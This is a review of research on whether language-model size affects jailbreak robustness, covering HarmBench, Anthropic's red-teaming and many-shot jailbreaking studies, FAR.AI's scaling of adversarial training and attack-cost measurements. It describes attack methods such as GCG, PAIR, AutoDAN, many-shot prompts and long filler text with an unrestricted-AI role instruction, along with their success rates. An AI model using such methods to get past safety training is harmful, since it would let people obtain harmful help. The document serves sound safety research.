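# Model Size and Jailbreak Robustness: HarmBench's Finding and the Scaling Studies That Followed

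## What HarmBench measured and what it found about model size

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Language models first learn to predict text, much of it from the internet, and after this stage a model will often continue a harmful document as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which is any training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Attackers have got past trained refusals with role-play, persuasion, and strings of near-gibberish that a computer search has tuned to the model.

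Robustness is how well a model keeps refusing under attack. Researchers measure it by attacking the model themselves, which is called red teaming. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, so a lower ASR means a more robust model. ASRs are not always comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two ASRs is sound when both estimate comparable quantities (similar harmful goals, the same standard of success, similar conditions for the attacker) and whoever judges the replies applies that standard correctly.

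Model size is the number of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is given in millions (M) or billions (B). Developers often release a model family, which is several sizes of model trained in much the same way. The larger members are usually more capable. If they also resisted jailbreaks better, the problem would shrink as developers built larger models. Otherwise, developers need another way to make models robust. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *HarmBench* that "robustness is independent of model size".

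### The earlier evidence

Mazeika and colleagues set their result against earlier work from the AI company Anthropic, which they cite for the view that larger models are harder to red team. The earlier finding was narrower than that. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. The assistant came in three sizes (2.7B, 13B and 52B) and, at each size, in four versions:

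- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with example conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that a preference model ranked least harmful;
- a version trained by RLHF.

Ganguli and colleagues measured attack success in two ways. Crowdworkers rated their own attacks from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The preference model also scored each conversation by its most harmful reply. On this score, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the scores for the other three versions stayed flat as size increased.

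Both measures have flaws. RLHF had trained the models to maximise the same kind of score used to evaluate them, so part of the trend may reflect larger models learning to score well. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Human ratings this noisy could have obscured a real but modest effect of size.

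### How HarmBench works

HarmBench replaces the crowdworkers with automated attacks and a fixed list of 510 "behaviours", each a specific harmful thing that someone might ask a model to do, in categories that range from cybercrime to harassment. Two hundred are standard behaviours, which are self-contained requests. Another 100 are contextual behaviours, which refer to an accompanying passage of background text that makes the request more specific and harder to answer with a search engine. A further 100 ask for copyrighted text. The remaining 110 involve images and are not used in the size comparison.

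Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks from 12 papers, 16 of them for text, against 33 models and defences. One of the strongest attacks is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the target model's internals to optimise a string added to the request. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. Other attacks paste the request into jailbreak templates shared online. As a baseline, the researchers also put each request to the models directly. The models all date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them, so the scores below describe only that generation.

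For a behaviour *y*, an attack *g* and a target model *f*, the score is

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*( *f*_T(*x*ᵢ), *y* )

Here *x*₁ to *x*_N are the attack's test cases, *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply to *x*ᵢ, cut off after *T* tokens (word fragments), and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Mazeika and colleagues set *T* to 512 for every model because they found that reply length alone could change the ASRs of earlier papers by up to 30%. They also had each model always pick its most probable next token, which removes chance from the replies.

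The classifier matters most for the question of size. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B for the job, and the resulting classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set. It counts an attack as successful if the model carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, so malicious code with bugs in it still counts. Without that rule, a small model could look safer than a large one merely because it was less capable. For copyright behaviours, the researchers instead used a text-matching method that registers a success only if the protected text appears in the reply.

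HarmBench meets much of what Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, since every model was tested with the same behaviours, reply settings and judge. Later scores labelled HarmBench may come from a simpler test. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a Stanford lab, covers responses from the HELM Safety leaderboard, whose operators request each behaviour directly, without jailbreaks.

### The size claim and the numbers behind it

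Mazeika and colleagues based their finding about size on four attacks and six model families, with models from 7B to 70B parameters. They found no correlation between robustness and size within families, but large differences between families. They inferred that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

The researchers' figure covers only four attacks. For a broader check, the table below averages their published ASRs over all 16 text attacks and all 400 text behaviours. For Qwen, it uses only the ten attacks they ran on all three model sizes.

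| Family | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 8.4% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 42.8% | 39.6% | – |
| Baichuan 2 | 38.0% | 43.0% | – |
| Qwen Chat (ten attacks) | 34.6% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Koala | 46.9% | 48.3% | – |
| Orca 2 | 45.0% | 44.9% | – |

The largest change across any row is five points, for Baichuan 2, whose larger model is less robust than its smaller one. Scores within a column range from 8% to almost 50%.

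Comparing Llama 2 Chat with Vicuna 1.5 gives the strongest evidence that fine-tuning affects robustness, because both families start from the same pretrained Llama 2 weights and come in the same sizes. Meta put its chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming and trained them on the results, while Vicuna's developers fine-tuned theirs on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4. Vicuna's average ASR is about five times as high as Llama 2 Chat's at both 7B and 13B. Orca 2, which also starts from Llama 2 and whose developers did not explicitly consider safety in fine-tuning, scores slightly worse than Vicuna.

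Mazeika and colleagues also experimented with their own method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks made against it. They kept a pool of 180 attack strings. At each training step, they drew eight and used GCG to optimize them against the current model. They then updated the model to make the harmful reply each attack was designed to produce less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Each step also included ordinary chat data to preserve the model's usefulness. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool. Training ran for 500 steps and took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

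They applied this to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that others had made from the same base. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time against Zephyr and 5.5% of the time against the R2D2 model, a difference of 64 points between models of the same size. The protection was much weaker against attacks unlike the one used in training. PAIR's ASR fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, since Zephyr had gone through an extra stage of preference training. Even so, no effect in the table above comes close to this one. The experiment covers only one size, so it does not show whether a larger model would gain more from the same training. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, studied the effect of scale on robustness later that year in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024).

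### How far the data carry the claim

Size could still affect robustness even though training matters a great deal, but the evidence on size is thin. The six families supply 14 models, and four of the families have only two sizes, 7B and 13B, which are less than a factor of two apart. A correlation computed from two points is always plus one or minus one, so these families can contribute to a pooled trend but cannot show one by themselves. Mazeika and colleagues state the result without a correlation coefficient or confidence interval, so a reader cannot tell how large an effect their data could have missed.

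Small samples can hide substantial trends. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR across seven models, which would be strong if real, but the p-value is 0.12. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also describes HarmBench's set of models as broad but lacking a representative sampling strategy.

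HarmBench's evidence on models above 14B comes from Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B. Mazeika and colleagues report no Qwen 72B scores for six of the 16 attacks, including GCG. All six optimise a string directly against the target model, so for this class of attack the only evidence above 14B comes from Llama 2 70B.

For the two families with three model sizes, splitting the results by type of behaviour also shows changes that partly cancel out in the averages. The Qwen copyright row uses nine attacks because the results for all behaviours have no score for the 72B model on the tenth.

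| Family and type of behaviour | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, standard | 7.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, contextual | 18.1% | 17.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, copyright | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen Chat, standard | 40.4% | 37.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen Chat, contextual | 54.3% | 54.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen Chat, copyright | 3.4% | 9.2% | 22.2% |

Copyright scores rise with model size in both families, which Mazeika and colleagues note as a caveat. Their plausible explanation is that small models cannot recite the protected text, and because copyright is the only category where an attempt does not count, their inability looks like safety. Qwen's overall average looks flat across sizes in the first table because its rising copyright scores offset a modest fall in the other categories.

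Most of the drop on Qwen's standard behaviours between 7B and 72B comes from one attack, AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them. Its ASR is 62.5% at 7B, 64.5% at 14B and 31.5% at 72B. Over the same three sizes, the ASR of the fixed human-written templates rises from 28.4% to 31.5% and then 42.2%. Whether the 72B model appears more or less robust than the 7B model therefore depends on which of these two attacks is used.

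On contextual behaviours, however, the 70B Llama 2 model does worse than the 7B and 13B models. GCG succeeds 58% of the time against each of the smaller models and 68% against the 70B. With 100 contextual behaviours, that ten-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so on its own it could be chance. But the 70B model has the highest ASR of the three on 13 of the 16 attacks. These are not independent tests, because they share the same behaviours. One of the 13 is a transfer version of GCG, which succeeded most often against the 70B model even though the researchers had optimised its strings on the 7B and 13B models, among others, and not on the 70B.

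Model skill may also explain part of this. The success criteria exclude vague or very short replies, and a contextual request requires the model to use a long passage, so a weaker model might be willing to comply but fail to produce a reply that counts. If so, the classifier separates refusal from competence less completely than it was designed to. Qwen's results fit this explanation poorly, because its ASR on the same contextual behaviours under PAIR falls from 80% to 71% to 56% as the model grows, while Llama 2's rises from 19% to 21% to 36%.

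Opposite slopes like these are why the lack of a consistent trend doesn't show that ASR is independent of model size. Independence would mean that, within a family, a model's size doesn't help predict its ASR, whatever the attack or request. HarmBench supports only the weaker claim that no consistent trend emerged across a handful of 2023 families and that any effect of size was small beside the effect of training. Size could still matter, depending on how developers train a model or how someone attacks it.

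Ganguli and colleagues had found that size improved robustness only after RLHF, and several of HarmBench's model families had little safety training, which may explain why size didn't help them. Llama 2 is HarmBench's best test of that explanation because it had the most thorough safety training of the six families, but it showed no overall gain in robustness at 70B. In newer models, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) found that ASR fell steeply with size within both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, though the small models ran locally in compressed form and the large ones ran on hosted services.

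## Experiments that train models of different sizes against attacks

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of size, because each family's developer also chose its data and safety training. For a more controlled test, researchers can train models that differ in little except size against the same attack, then measure how well each one resists it. Mazeika and colleagues tried adversarial training on only one 7B model, while the FAR.AI team tried it on models that varied in size by a factor of more than a thousand.

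Howe, Zając and colleagues presented the first results in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues then published a preprint (2024) and a final paper at the main ICML conference (2025), both titled *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The final paper added a second model family, larger models, three more tasks and a third attack, and it changed the explanation of how size helps.

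Research on image recognition gave some reason to expect that larger models would resist attacks better. Xie and Yuille (2019) found that deeper networks were more robust, and Huang and colleagues (2023) found that width mattered too. But as Howe and colleagues point out, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with computation and concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

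### Why the team used classifiers

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of ten models trained on the same dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The team turned each model into a classifier that picks one of two labels, by replacing its final layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 labelled examples. The classifiers have between 7.6M and 11.6B parameters. The team also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 14B parameters. This second family is newer and more capable than Pythia, but it comes in fewer sizes and its training data is not public.

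The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models on the six classification tasks before any attack, using the worst training run at each size.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6M | 11.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | whether two strings are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
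| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | in which of two conversations an AI assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | in which of two conversations an AI assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

An attack on these tasks succeeds if it makes the model choose the wrong label, for example by getting a spam email past the filter, so none of them involves a jailbreak in the usual sense. The advantage is that a wrong label is unambiguous, whereas someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Very small models can also do most of these tasks well, so researchers can compare a wide range of sizes. Classifiers matter in their own right, since companies use them to filter content.

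A seventh task tests refusal directly. The team gave the Qwen2.5 Instruct (chat) models harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged whether the models answered.

On every task, the team counted only the examples a model got right before the attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly and the attack flips 450 of those, the ASR is 50%. Counting the 100 original mistakes as successful attacks would make weak models look less robust than they are. HarmBench's copyright scores, by contrast, made weak models look safer than they are. The rule works less well for Helpful and Harmless. A model that is right about 60% of the time on a two-way choice is often guessing, and an attack can probably flip a lucky guess easily.

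All three attacks add a short string to the end of the input. RandomToken tries strings of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG optimises ten tokens, and the team ran it separately on each input, which makes the attack very strong. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step. Unlike GCG, it does not need access to the model's internals.

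### Results without safety training

Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the 7.6M Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the 11.6B model. On Spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7B than at 124M. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as inconsistent. Larger models did somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the results on Helpful were unclear.

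Chance explains some of this unevenness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the team's July 2024 summary of the early work, describes fine-tuning several copies of the same Pythia model, saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The copies varied widely in robustness even though their training histories were almost identical. The team found that these chance differences could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The team suggests that training can arrive at many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, but that only some of them withstand attacks.

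Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by spending more. They counted attack compute in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and divided it by the compute used to pretrain the target. Each step of GCG costs more on a larger model, and for Pythia the pretraining cost rises in the same proportion, so a given number of steps is the same fraction at every size. They then fitted a line for each model:

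log₁₀( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* · log₁₀(*κ*) + *b*

Here *p* is the ASR and *κ* is the attack compute. While *p* is small, doubling the compute multiplies *p* by about 2 to the power *a*, so when *a* is smaller, extra compute raises *p* less. The table shows how *a* changes with each tenfold increase in the size of a Pythia model attacked with GCG. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that model size accounts for.

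| Task | Change in *a* per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |

On two of the six tasks, extra attack compute clearly helps less against larger models. The team fitted the same lines for BEAST on Pythia and for both attacks on Qwen2.5, using Spam and Harmless each time. Of those six fits, three rise with model size and three fall, and none has an R² above 0.47. More attack compute raised the ASR smoothly for every model, so ASR varies much more regularly with attack compute than with model size.

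The Instruct models showed a more consistent trend, with each larger model from 0.5B to 14B resisting GCG better than the one before. The ASR may understate this trend because it counts only requests that a model refused before the attack. Without an attack, the 0.5B model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the 14B model, so its ASR leaves out far more of them.

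Howe and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which the Instruct models had received and the classifiers had not. They argue that larger models learn more from each example in such training, and note that the Instruct results resemble those of classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of safety training. The Instruct models performed a different task from the classifiers, and the experiment did not control how much safety training models of each size received.

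### Training against the attack

The adversarial training experiments do control this. In the 2025 version, the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a fine-tuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked examples.
2. Attack 200 training examples, optimising the strings against the current model, and add the results to the pool with their correct labels.
3. Put together 1,000 examples for the round. Up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are clean. Once the pool is larger than that, favour recent examples and those the model finds hardest.
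4. Train the model on the 1,000 examples, save a copy and return to step 2 with a stronger attack.

The number of GCG steps per example rose from 8 at the start of training to 64 by the end. The largest Pythia models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so that each size would use a similar amount of compute. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed level or improved.

On several tasks, the training cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach a given ASR, so they were more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient. The compute per round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a round for the 6.7B model takes about 54 times as much as a round for the 124M model. To match the smaller model's total compute, the larger one would have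 to need only one fifty-fourth as many rounds, and the actual reduction was far smaller.

Which kind of efficiency matters depends on whether attack examples or compute is scarcer. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* notes that examples are scarce when people have to write the attacks by hand, and that a larger model makes better use of them. If a program can generate attacks easily, compute is the main constraint, and a smaller model reaches the same robustness with less of it.

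Howe and colleagues claimed a smaller benefit from size in the 2025 version of their paper than in the 2024 version. In 2024, they reported that larger models learned faster and levelled off at a lower ASR. Those experiments stopped at about 1B parameters and 30 rounds, and the team warned that small models might catch up if they trained for more rounds, using as much compute as the larger ones. In 2025, they found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not widen it, which suggests that they need fewer rounds mostly because they start ahead.

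### Attacks the training did not cover

Attackers can choose methods that the defender did not train against, so the team also tested the trained models on other attacks. Size made little difference when the new attack was close to the one used in training. Models of all sizes trained against GCG resisted both a version of it that ran for twice as many steps and BEAST, a weaker attack.

Howe and colleagues got opposite results in the two versions of their paper when they trained models against a weak attack, RandomToken, and tested them with a stronger one, GCG. In 2024, only the larger models benefited, and the team suggested that these models had learned a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. In 2025, the small models gained more. GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, though most attacks still succeeded. Longer training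 may explain the reversal, since the smallest models trained against RandomToken for up to 250 rounds in 2025, compared with 10 in the earlier test.

Larger models had a clearer advantage when the team moved the attack string. The models had been trained against strings at the end of the input, and the team tested them with the string inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered, as the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model coped with the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless.

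No model size reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the very start of the input. The test took a lot of compute, so the team ran it only once per model and, for Pythia on Spam, only up to 2.6B parameters. Whether a much larger model would resist the attack is unknown. The models may have learned to distrust text near the end of the input, which would explain the failure. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar weakness at 7B, where training against GCG gave little protection from PAIR.

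### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from spending

Both sides can spend more, and Howe and colleagues compared what each gets for it. For Pythia models from 7.6M to 6.7B on the Spam task, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute GCG then needs, per input, to reach an ASR of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

*A* = *k* · *D*^*s*

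*D* is the defender's compute, *A* is the attacker's, *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height. If the defender doubles *D*, the attacker has to multiply *A* by 2^*s* to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker would also have to double its compute. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much, and the defender would have to quadruple its own compute to make the attacker double.

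Every slope the team measured was below 1, but they do not give the values, so the 0.5 here is only an illustration. For a model of fixed size, doubling compute on both sides therefore favors the attacker. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

However, the lines for larger models sit higher and further to the left. A larger *k* means that the attacker needs more compute for the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues predict that if the lines keep shifting as models grow, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They also describe adversarial training as increasingly effective on larger models. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that large and small models improve at similar rates, unless it refers only to this shift in the lines.

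The forecast assumes that the trend continues, that the attacker keeps using a method like the one the defender trained against, and that neither side finds a much more efficient technique. It also assumes that the attacker runs the attack on the large model itself, whereas HarmBench's transfer attack on Llama 2 70B reused strings optimised on other models. The defender's side of the plot leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is fair only if the developer was going to build it anyway. As the team point out, a more capable model is also a more attractive target, so attackers may be willing to spend more on it.

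The comparison favors the attacker in one respect, because it counts only the compute needed to attack a single input. A developer does adversarial training once, but someone who needs many successful attacks has to use that much compute for each one, unless one string works on many inputs.

### Limits of the study and how it bears on HarmBench

Almost all of the evidence comes from classifiers, and the only experiment on refusal used one family of chat models that Howe and colleagues did not train themselves. They tested a single defence. They note that some forms of adversarial training need less compute and could shift the balance towards the defender, and that AI companies probably combine several defences. All three attacks add meaningless strings, so the results may not apply to role-play, persuasion or many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying.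 The models are also small by current standards. None has more than 14B parameters, and the adversarial training on Qwen2.5 stopped at 7B.

The study is consistent with HarmBench's data. The two barely overlap in model size, because HarmBench's smallest models have 7B parameters, but where they can be compared, they mostly agree. Howe and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size without safety training, and HarmBench found none in families such as Vicuna that had received little of it. The FAR.AI results also suggest why HarmBench could easily have missed a real effect. Most of its families come in only two similar sizes, and if random variation in training affects chat models as much as it affected the classifiers, it could hide the effect of such a small difference in size.

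Llama 2 Chat is harder to explain because, on the FAR.AI account, its thorough safety training should have made the larger versions more robust than the smaller ones, and they were not. This may be because Meta's testers wrote their attacks by hand, while many of HarmBench's attacks came from automated searches. Size may have helped little against attacks so unlike those in training, as it helped little when the FAR.AI team moved the string to the front. Testing this would require giving 7B, 13B and 70B chat models the same safety training and then attacking them with both familiar and unfamiliar methods, which neither team did.

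## Experiments that change the kind and cost of the attack

The FAR.AI experiments left open whether size helps against attacks that do not rely on meaningless strings. Researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were easier to break with an attack that uses very long prompts. A group in Toronto later measured how much computation three attacks need against small and large models. Size helped a good deal against one attack and very little against the other two.

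### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, and by early 2024 some held a million or more. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the extra room. The attacker fills the prompt with examples, called shots, of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that the attack becomes more effective as the number of shots increases, following a power law up to hundreds of shots.

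Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. When the final request was for deceptive content, the model gave a harmful reply 0.4% of the time after one shot, 18% after 32, 51% after 128 and 73% after 205. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

HarmBench did not include this attack, so a separate group within the team, using its own code, tried it on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. With 128 shots it succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, which had been one of the most robust models in HarmBench. PAIR, the most successful attack Mazeika and colleagues had run on that model, reached 2%. GPT-4 judged the new replies in place of HarmBench's classifier, but this probably does not explain the gap, because the two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample and GPT-4 was usually the stricter when they disagreed.

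To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues looked at the probability that a model assigns to a given harmful reply. This probability can rise measurably while actual successes are still too rare to count. They fitted the law

E[−log *P*(harmful response)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*n* is the number of shots and *P* is the probability of the harmful reply. The left-hand side is an average over many requests and falls towards zero as the harmful reply becomes certain. *C* sets the model's starting resistance, *α* is the speed at which it learns from the prompt, and *K* is the level that resistance approaches as the prompt gets longer. If *K* is zero, *C* sets the height of the line on log-log axes and *α* sets its steepness.

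### Why larger models may be more vulnerable

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted the law to each. Larger models tended to have a larger *α*, and attacks on them tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of success.

A hypothetical example shows how much a small difference in *α* can change the number of shots an attack needs. Suppose that *K* is zero and the attacker needs to reduce −log *P* to a tenth of its one-shot value. That takes 10^(1/*α*) shots, which is 100 for a model with *α* = 0.5 and about 316 for one with *α* = 0.4. If the one-shot value were 5, this reduction would raise the probability of the harmful reply from 0.7% to 61%.

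The result also depends on *C*, so the model that learns faster is not necessarily weaker at every prompt length. If the model with the *α* of 0.5 also had a *C* 50% higher than the other model's, it would be more resistant up to about 58 shots and less resistant after that. A benchmark of short prompts could therefore rank two models in the opposite order to a test with hundreds of shots.

Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) offers an explanation for the size effect. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and larger models tend to be better at this, at least on some tasks. Anil and colleagues found that in-context learning on six harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions, follows the same kind of power law as the attack. If the attack works this way, it relies on an ability developers want models to have, so removing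 the weakness could make the models less useful.

The size result warrants caution because the models are proprietary and Anil and colleagues label them only from "tiny" to "huge", without parameter counts. They also report no error bars, arguing that similar trends across several datasets are more valuable than one precise measurement.

Their appendix also complicates the explanation. They fit a joint law for size and number of shots to an older family of models with up to 52B parameters, using the same *α* for every size and letting only the floor, *K*, vary. The law fits two harmless datasets well, which suggests that larger models did not learn those tasks faster from the prompt. It did not fit a third dataset, which tests whether a model will give answers typical of a psychopath. The link between size and *α* may therefore hold for only some tasks.

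### What training does to the power law

Ordinary safety training changed *C* but not *α*. Anil and colleagues fitted the law at successive points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With more training, the model became less likely to give a harmful reply to a request with no examples, but its resistance still fell at the same rate as shots were added. In the invented example, training that doubled *C* would multiply the number of shots needed by 4 for the faster learner, with an *α* of 0.5, and by 5.7 for the model with an *α* of 0.4, so it would protect the faster learner less. Such training could be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but a long enough prompt would still succeed.

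Training on the attack itself did no better. The team fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten shots and tested it on attacks of up to 30, and again *C* rose while *α* hardly changed. Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more effective. In one test with 205 shots, adding warnings before and after the user's text cut the ASR from 61% to 2%, though the team did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

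Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Half of the attacks marked the speakers' turns with made-up labels instead of the model's own. This training flattened the slope, in some cases completely. After 48 shots of an assistant insulting the user, two AI judges rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

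Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the result to the made-up labels, because without them the training did not generalise to new attacks. If developers can train *α* down to zero, it no longer matters that larger models start with a higher *α*. But the experiment covers a single 8B model and at most 48 shots, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a larger model or against hundreds of shots.

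### Many-shot attacks on open models

Outside researchers can't easily check Anthropic's size comparison, but they can run the same attack on open models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) did so in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests that models had refused without an attack, put the examples in five random orders, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table shows the ASR when the prompt opened with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. At 512 shots, the examples filled all 128,000 tokens.

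| Model | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |

At 512 shots, the larger Qwen models are much more robust than the smaller ones, but among the Llama models the attack succeeds only against the largest. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may explain the 8B result but not the 70B result.

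Nearly all of the difference appears when the prompt doubles from 256 to 512 shots. It may therefore depend more on how each model performs near the limit of its context window than on how quickly it learns from examples. Kim and colleagues also filled the window with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples and found that prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. Even meaningless filler text worked. A full window of filler, combined with an instruction to play an unrestricted AI, succeeded 95% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and 5% of the time against the 8B model. Filler has no harmful pattern for a model to copy, so in-context learning cannot be the only reason that long prompts weaken refusals.

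The two studies also measure different things. When Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B more shots, the probability of a harmful reply rose steadily, as the power law predicts, but the ASR stayed near zero at most prompt lengths. Anil and colleagues based their size comparison on such probabilities, so it is good evidence that the probability of a harmful reply rose faster with added shots in the larger Claude models, but weaker evidence about how often those models would have given one.

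### Counting what an attack costs

An ASR usually tells us how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries, and treats a cheap try and an expensive one alike. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the cost as well. They attacked the 0.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct on 200 HarmBench behaviours, using three attacks:

- GCG, which searches for an effective string;
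- PAIR, with Qwen2.5 7B as the attacking model against every target;
- a template attack, which picks at random from eight fixed ways of presenting the request.

Each attack had up to ten steps and stopped at its first success, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran every test with ten random seeds. They calculated how much computation an attack had used per request, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests. They measured computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

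| Attack and measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, ASR | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR, ASR | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates, ASR | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| GCG, TFLOPs to reach 50% | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR, TFLOPs to reach 50% | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates, TFLOPs to reach 50% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Larger models resisted GCG better, but size had little effect on the success of the other two attacks. Results were much the same on JailbreakBench, a benchmark that shares some requests with HarmBench.

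Two features of the design limit what can be learned about size from these ASRs. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which Anil and colleagues ran for 500 steps when they combined it with their own attack. The 7B model's lower ASR shows that it resists for longer, but a longer attack might still break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count as successes requests that a model would have answered without any attack. Howe and colleagues found that the 0.5B model refuses far fewer harmful requests than larger models do when there is no attack, so part of the gap between 0.5B and 7B probably reflects ordinary refusals.

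PAIR's scores may be too high at every model size, because the judge saw the rewritten request, not the original. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, a question about illegal downloads had turned into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge still marked the reply unsafe. If many successes were like this, they could hide a real effect of size. A more capable attacking model might also change the result.

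Training made a larger difference than size in the same study. The researchers ran the template attack on four versions of Tulu 3 8B, saved at different stages of training. The ASR was 100% for the base model, 50% after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The Qwen models differ in size by a factor of 14, but their ASRs under the same attack differ by only five points.

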